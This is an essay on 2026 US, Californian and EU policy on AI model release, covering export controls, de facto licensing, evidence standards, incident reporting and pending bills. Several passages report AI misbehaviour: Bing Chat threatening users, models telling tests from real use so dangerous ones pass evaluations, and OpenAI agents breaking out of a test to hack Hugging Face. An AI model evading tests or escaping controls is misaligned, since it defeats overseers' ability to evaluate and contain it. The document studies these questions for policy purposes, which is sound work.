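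In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. This suggests its members doubted that existing law covered such use, although legislators sometimes pass bills only to clarify the law.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that Commerce had no statutory authority for the directive and invoked the major questions doctrine, which had been central to the Supreme Court's decision against Trump's emergency tariffs in February. The doctrine fits this case much better than Biden's reporting duty, because the directive took a product away from hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

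On these arguments, Commerce had a good claim to control the weights but a weak claim to control ordinary use. The directive did the most damage to ordinary use, since nearly everyone who lost access was an ordinary customer.

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the directive also harmed American companies by giving foreign customers a reason not to depend on them. It notes that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open model the next day and advertised its borderless access. Z.ai can't have built a model overnight, so the directive probably affected its advertising more than its plans. The concern about trust is still reasonable, because a foreign hospital or bank now knows that it can lose access to an American model within hours.

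### The case for calling it licensing

De facto licensing means that companies must in practice get government approval that no law requires. Trump had disclaimed any mandatory licence in his order of 2 June, ten days before Commerce sent its letter. Events later that month made his critics doubt that the disclaimer meant much.

On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had requested the limited preview. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and told customers the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic, but OpenAI was responding to a request, and no one has reported an order.

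In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Conner argues that the label fits because the government now sets the standards for new frontier models, influences who gets them first and decides when the public can have them. He concedes that no single step created a licence, but argues that a request means something different once companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. HSF Kramer similarly considers the review scheme in Trump's order formally voluntary but risky to refuse.

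Sacks's account supports Conner, perhaps more than Sacks intended. If officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable and imposed controls when it declined, the request was compulsory in practice. The threat of controls can work even without a sound legal basis. A company that expects to win in court may still give in, because a model that is off the market for months during the case could lose most of its commercial value.

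There are also good arguments against the label. Anthropic launched Fable on 9 June after government testing, and nobody has suggested that it needed permission. The government intervened only after it learned of a specific problem, much as a regulator might recall a faulty car. OpenAI's delay lasted less than two weeks, and the company may have had its own reasons to cooperate, such as avoiding blame if criminals misused the model. Two cases within a month are also weak evidence of a lasting system.

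The label fits what happened to GPT-5.6 better than what happened to Fable. Commerce imposed a licence requirement on foreign access to Fable, but the effect on Americans was closer to a recall. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, a finished product, at the government's request and launched it widely only after officials agreed. It is less clear whether other companies now need the same agreement, because the review framework is secret. The clearest evidence that they don't would be a developer that refused a request and released its model without being punished, but no such case is publicly known.

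An informal system can also be worse for companies than an official licence. An applicant for a licence usually knows the criteria and the deadline, receives reasons for a refusal and can appeal. OpenAI had no published criteria to meet and no formal decision to challenge. Conner worries that a president could use the same discretion to favour a friendly company or demand changes to a model's political content. He has no evidence that this has happened, but a secret process would make it hard for outsiders to find out. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, provided that Congress creates that power by law and officials have to justify their decisions with technical facts.

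## How much evidence should come before a rule

Congress could settle much of the legal dispute over blocking AI models by passing a law that authorizes officials to do it. It would then have to decide what officials must find before they block a model. A demanding standard of proof protects companies from mistaken or politically motivated orders, but it will sometimes force officials to let a dangerous model go on sale. Researchers have argued about the right standard since 2024, and legislators in California, Brussels and Washington have chosen very different ones.

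### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a shared review of the evidence, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it, and British government staff coordinate it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

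Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The report summarises published research, without running new experiments or recommending policies. An advisory panel nominated by thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say. By contrast, government delegates approve the summary of each major UN climate report line by line. The AI report's process stops diplomats from weakening the findings, but it also means that no government has committed itself to them.

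The 2025 International AI Safety Report gave the name "evidence dilemma" to a problem officials had faced since 2023. If governments act early on weak evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make harm impossible to prevent.

The findings changed noticeably in the year between the two editions.

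| Subject | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Some models could write better technical plans than people with doctorates, but the practical effect was unclear | Several companies had added safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices |
| Cyberattacks | Models could do tasks of low and medium complexity, and state-backed groups were exploring their use | Criminals and state-backed groups were actively using AI in their operations |
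| Loss of control | Experts disagreed about the likelihood, but broadly agreed that existing models lacked the necessary abilities | Models still lacked those abilities but were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously |
| Testing | Testers relied mainly on spot checks, which often miss hazards | Models had become more likely to tell a test from real use |

The evidence on cyberattacks changed the most, shifting from what models could do to what people were doing with them. On biology, the main change was in how companies behaved. A company that "can't rule out" a danger is saying that it doesn't know, which is a good reason for caution but doesn't show officials how large the danger is. The finding on testing suggests that one of the main sources of evidence is getting less reliable, so more research may not resolve the dilemma.

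An annual review also goes out of date quickly. Bengio's team published two short updates in late 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. Even so, the 2026 edition appeared two months before Anthropic announced Mythos and five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The argument against waiting for proof

Bengio and his colleagues described a choice between acting and waiting, but governments can also pass a rule that produces the missing evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that this should come first. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

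1. The available evidence is a biased sample of AI's risks.
2. Governments that insist on strong evidence will therefore neglect risks that are hard to study or that companies keep to themselves.
3. Companies that regulation would hurt have a reason to keep the evidence weak and then complain that it is weak.
4. Ignorance is therefore a reason to pass rules that reveal risks, even if it is sometimes a reason to postpone rules that restrict what companies can do.

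Their example of hidden evidence is Bing Chat, which Microsoft launched in February 2023. The chatbot sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never publicly explained the cause, so other researchers couldn't learn from it.

Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a model that insults an ethnic group and train it to stop, but the same model may still associate that group with worse jobs or worse character, which is much harder to detect. A government that acted only on well-measured harms would deal with the insults and miss the associations.

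Dangers without a precedent are even harder to judge. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch, in 1986. Nine successes are much weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If each flight had a 28 per cent chance of disaster, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of nine safe flights in a row. But engineers had better evidence than this record, because they had found damage to the rubber seals after earlier flights. The example therefore supports collecting reports of near misses at least as much as it supports acting without evidence.

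The third step of the argument relies on history. Tobacco companies and, later, fossil fuel companies funded research that cast doubt on the dangers of their products and argued that governments should wait for more research. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", and the physicist Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". They present these quotes alongside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a California AI bill and ask readers to guess who wrote what.

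### Fifteen ways to get more evidence

The fourth step depends on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though "not necessarily decisive". They propose 15 goals for process rules:

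- The government sets up an institute to study AI risks and evaluate systems.
- Developers register their most advanced systems and document nine things in all, counting the registration: intended uses and basic facts such as scale, their own risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks to society, effects after release, security measures, computing resources and shutdown procedures.
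- Authorities see these documents in full and the public sees redacted versions. Courts can compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors.
- Developers label AI-generated content and report serious incidents promptly, and the law protects whistleblowers.

By their count, the EU fully met nine of these goals in February 2025 and partly met five more. The United States fully met one, because it had an AI institute. No country they examined let courts compare developers' documents.

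Governments that require AI developers to document risks do so because companies otherwise have a reason not to write things down. Lawyers commonly warn engineers that an email about a possible defect could help the other side in a lawsuit. If every developer has to assess its risks, and courts can see who did it badly, a company gains less by staying ignorant. It may still fill the documents with bland language, so the requirement's value depends heavily on whether experts read them.

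Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the burden of such rules negligible. They count unnecessary paperwork but not the damage from a leak. A process rule can also have the same effect as a substantive one. If a required independent assessment takes eight weeks and must come before release, it keeps the product off the market just as a temporary ban would.

### Where the two camps agree

In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that if policymakers choose "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues criticized the article, calling its proposed milestones "unworkably vague" and complaining that five of the 17 researchers had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Those ties are a good reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

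Bommasani and a larger group made a fuller case in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in the journal Science in July 2025. They wanted scientific understanding rather than hype to guide policy, and pointed out that different fields of policy already accept different kinds of evidence. They also wanted policy to speed up the production of evidence. Among other things, they proposed that governments should:

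- give companies incentives to test models before release;
- require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices;
- monitor harm after release;
- protect independent researchers who test models in good faith.

Casper and colleagues' list includes most of this too. Both groups think that governments can demand information before anyone has proved that AI is dangerous, and that a severe restriction needs more evidence than a reporting duty. Their disagreement sounded much larger than it was, partly because "evidence-based policy" can mean either using the best evidence available or refusing to act until the evidence improves.

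They still differ over what to do if the evidence about a severe danger stays weak. Bommasani's group would be slow to impose a restriction, while Casper and colleagues would be more willing because they expect evidence about the worst dangers to stay weak for reasons unrelated to the size of those dangers. Neither group specified a probability or test result that would be enough to justify one.

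### Tobacco, encryption and nuclear power

Tobacco is a poor analogy for the most serious AI risks. By 1965, researchers had spent 15 years publishing studies that linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused the disease in men, so tobacco companies were denying strong evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will help someone start an epidemic, so a person who asks for more evidence isn't necessarily doing what those companies did.

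Climate change and the ozone layer are closer parallels to AI, because scientists predicted the damage before they could detect it. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-destroying chemicals in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer. But the chemists who predicted the damage had a precise mechanism that others could test in a laboratory. Forecasts of extinction from AI have no comparable mechanism, as Narayanan and Kapoor complained. The evidence on cyberattacks comes closer to that standard, since testers can watch a model break into a practice network.

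Governments have also been too cautious in some cases. Until the late 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption much like a weapon and generally let companies export only software with weak keys. Officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use strong encryption to hide their communications. But foreign programmers could write it themselves, and ordinary customers got worse security. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000, but the weak methods remained in much software. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many browsers and websites to use them.

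Someone who opposed those controls in 1995 by asking for evidence would have sounded much like the tobacco lobby, but would have been largely right. The resemblance Casper and colleagues point out between quotations therefore shows only that people with bad motives also use this argument.

Nuclear power shows how a precaution can cause deaths. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany began closing its reactors early and burned more coal as a result. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. This illustrates Sunstein's objection to strong precaution, because removing one danger increased another. It doesn't prove that the closures were a mistake, since a serious accident or a leak of radioactive waste would also have harmed people.

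Historical examples can't show how often warnings turn out to be right. Suppose regulators hear 100 warnings about new technologies and 20 are correct. A writer looking for cases in which governments waited and people died could find up to 20, and a writer looking for false alarms could find 80, without either knowing about the other's cases.

Encryption controls and reactor closures were substantive restrictions, so they are not evidence against a duty to report. They are much more relevant to concerns about a law that lets officials block a model, particularly if the law works by controlling exports, as the June 2026 directive against Anthropic did.

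### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, and to be able to shut their models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The rule was substantive, though developers would have made the first judgement about which risks were unreasonable.

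Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He gave two main reasons in his veto message:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.
- It applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model, without asking whether anyone was using it in a risky setting.

He also objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and wrote that regulation should be based on evidence and science. But he agreed with the bill's supporters that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, so his complaint was more about the quality of the analysis than the lack of a disaster.

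Newsom asked a group of experts for that analysis. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, led the work, published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. All three also signed the Science article the following month, and Bommasani helped write both. In the report, they rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. They wrote that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. They recommended transparency, independent assessment, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events. They also discussed the tobacco and energy industries as cases where companies knew more about the danger than the public did.

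SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, follows much of this advice. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who raise concerns and lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million for each violation, but it doesn't give anyone the power to block a release.

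SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations that Newsom criticised when he vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier. This is less inconsistent than it looks because, as Heim and Koessler argued, a crude threshold matters less when the duties attached to it are light. Newsom's warning that smaller models could also be dangerous has held up well, since some of Anthropic's leading models used less compute than the threshold.

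SB 53's definition of an incident is a bigger weakness in a law meant to gather evidence. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face killed and injured nobody, so it would not meet that requirement. Officials would learn of the near misses that matter most for prevention only if those also involved something else the law covers, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

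### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act gives little detail on how developers should assess and reduce the systemic risks of general-purpose models. Thirteen independent experts filled in the details in a code of practice, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can voluntarily sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the law, but those that don't sign must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

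Signatories have to consider four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, a signatory defines levels of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and decides in advance which levels it would accept. It must leave a margin for error and can't release a model whose risk it judges unacceptable. It also sends the Commission a report on each model and normally has to bring in independent evaluators.

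The code goes further than SB 53, which makes a developer describe its approach but doesn't require it to hold back an unsafe model. The code is also stricter about reporting incidents. Companies must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if they don't yet know the cause.

The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself. The Commission can ask the provider to reduce a risk if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", and it can also ask the provider to withdraw the model. This standard doesn't require proof of harm, but a vague fear wouldn't meet it. Its main weakness is that the Commission needs enough expert staff to do the evaluation. Until it has them, providers decide for themselves which models to put on the market.

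### If-then commitments

The European code is partly a system of if-then commitments, which fix in advance the finding that triggers a duty. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, explained the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that customers can't easily get that help and that thieves can't steal the weights, and must delay the model if those protections aren't ready.

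People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe can still agree on a commitment that imposes expensive duties only after a test shows that a model has reached a set threshold. Those who think models will never reach it expect the commitment to cost almost nothing, while those who expect models to reach it next year get protection in time. Tying the duties to a test result also addresses the complaint that regulation rests on speculation. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds of this kind and, in the extreme, not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them.

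A commitment that depends on a trigger has almost no force if nobody can measure that trigger. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warned that the most important parts of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that "do not yet exist".

Even a fairly good test can leave people disagreeing about whether a model is dangerous. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. The test detects the ability 80 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless models. If it flags the model, the chance that the model is dangerous rises to 64 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 2.3 per cent.

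A law that let officials act when danger was more likely than not would stop a model only if it was flagged, while a law that made developers show that the chance of danger was below 1 per cent would stop it either way. The evidence is the same under both laws, so the outcome depends on who has to prove what. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and chose the stronger safeguards. Another company with the same results could have decided that its own commitment didn't require them.

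When models can recognise tests, more of the dangerous ones pass. Voluntary commitments have the further drawback that the company sets the threshold and can move it, often just when complying would become expensive.

### The accord of September 2026

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 contains promises but no triggers. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX).

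They promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an independent auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the results. They also agreed to stop models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", as The Straits Times reported, an obvious response to that summer's break-ins. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

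In December the companies agreed to dates, which Stan lists:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

No date has been set for the auditors to finish.

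The accord could still produce useful evidence. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity, according to a New York Times report that Duball cites. An outside auditor might bring such concerns to the board. But the auditor checks controls that the company designed, and a bad result doesn't oblige the company to delay a model or the government to act. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but they didn't specify what would have to happen first.

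### What would let the government block a model

Congress had made little progress by September 2026, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Duball writes that House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters the House's earlier AI task force report had been "rendered obsolete" by new technology. Johnson treated this as a difficulty for legislation, but it is also a good argument for laws that provide for ongoing evidence collection, since any single review will become outdated.

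The FRONTIER Act has changed most. Its sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, released an earlier draft on 4 June, two days after Trump's order on voluntary testing, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Under that draft, an attorney general could go to court if an independent verifier found a product too dangerous to release, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

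In the July version, licensed private organisations would assess whether each of the largest developers had an adequate safety framework, and an auditor would check that the developer followed it. The Commerce Department would intervene "only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. Trahan revised the bill again in November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

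Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican among them, are drafting the SAFE AI Act. The comparison below draws on Hashim and colleagues, the Foundation for American Innovation and Jacobs's office.

| Bill | Who does the checking | What lets the government block a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | An imminent catastrophic risk, in the July version |
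| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The developer has no approval to release it |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary considers it unacceptably dangerous; emergency orders need "a serious and immediate danger" |

If a new model beat every virologist on written tests but no one had run a laboratory trial with it, officials would struggle to block it under the July version of FRONTIER. They would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, and an attacker might need months to turn the model's advice into a weapon. This requirement suits a model that is already attacking computer networks much better than one whose weights a developer is about to publish, even though nobody can reverse publication.

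Under MONITOR, a developer would need officials' approval to release a model, so officials wouldn't have to prove anything beforehand. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which critics already call de facto licensing. An official system would at least give companies a decision they could challenge. But if the regulator had no good test for biological danger, it would have to approve or refuse a model without knowing how dangerous it was.

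SAFE lies between the two. The government would set safety standards, test the virology model against them and decide whether the danger was acceptable, so it could act on strong test results without waiting for an emergency. Evaluators would see models before internal use as well as before release, which matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test. The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. That power is the hardest to justify with evidence about a particular model, because it would apply to models that don't exist yet.

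The SAFE sponsors cite more evidence than Biden did in 2023. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs refers to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer adds experts' warnings. The break-ins are good evidence that companies' own controls have failed, but not much evidence about whether government standards would have worked better.

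The July FRONTIER Act would also gather better evidence than SB 53. It would count the theft of weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised that version for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations and for overriding state safeguards. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

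### Too much too soon, or too little too late

Supporters of light regulation think that even these standards let the government act on too little evidence. The venture capitalist Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a more political case in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Trump wants light regulation and can veto anything stricter, so Londono sees an opening for a modest law that deals with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

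The case for light-touch regulation is strongest against rules that are hard to undo. Once a licensing office has staff and procedures, and companies have paid to comply, it may remain in place even after the evidence no longer supports it. Reporting requirements can also lead to restrictions. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happens, it will be because people found the reports persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy should work. That holds if officials assess the reports honestly, but an agency that wants more power may not judge them fairly.

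Casado's test is much harder to defend as a general rule. It requires the government to know the marginal risk before regulating, but companies hold most of the information needed to measure that risk. Without a law that makes companies share this information, the government could wait indefinitely.

Other critics have the opposite worry, that gathering information will replace setting limits. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that in September, Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that Senate negotiations would let the industry police itself. The break-even method can illustrate the danger. Suppose that a model would bring its users $10 billion in a year but, if it is dangerous, would do $1 trillion of damage. Blocking it for the year costs users the $10 billion and prevents all of the damage, while a reporting duty costs $1 million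 and prevents a thousandth of it.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Net benefit of reporting | Net benefit of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | −$0.5 million | −$9.5 billion |
| 0.5% | $4 million | −$5 billion |
| 5% | $49 million | $40 billion |

At 0.5 per cent, reporting is worthwhile and blocking would be a serious mistake. Both Casper's and Bommasani's groups have this situation in mind. At 5 per cent, reporting is still worthwhile, but a government that required only reporting would give up nearly all the protection it could have had. A reporting law is easy to justify at almost any level of danger, so justifying one doesn't show that it is enough.

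Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power would start almost at once. During those 18 months, officials would have only that power, which requires the strongest evidence of danger, and little of the testing that could provide it. Regulators need time to hire evaluators and write standards, and a rushed test could be worse than none. But at the pace Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber task a model can complete would grow about 14-fold before the government's ordinary testing powers began.
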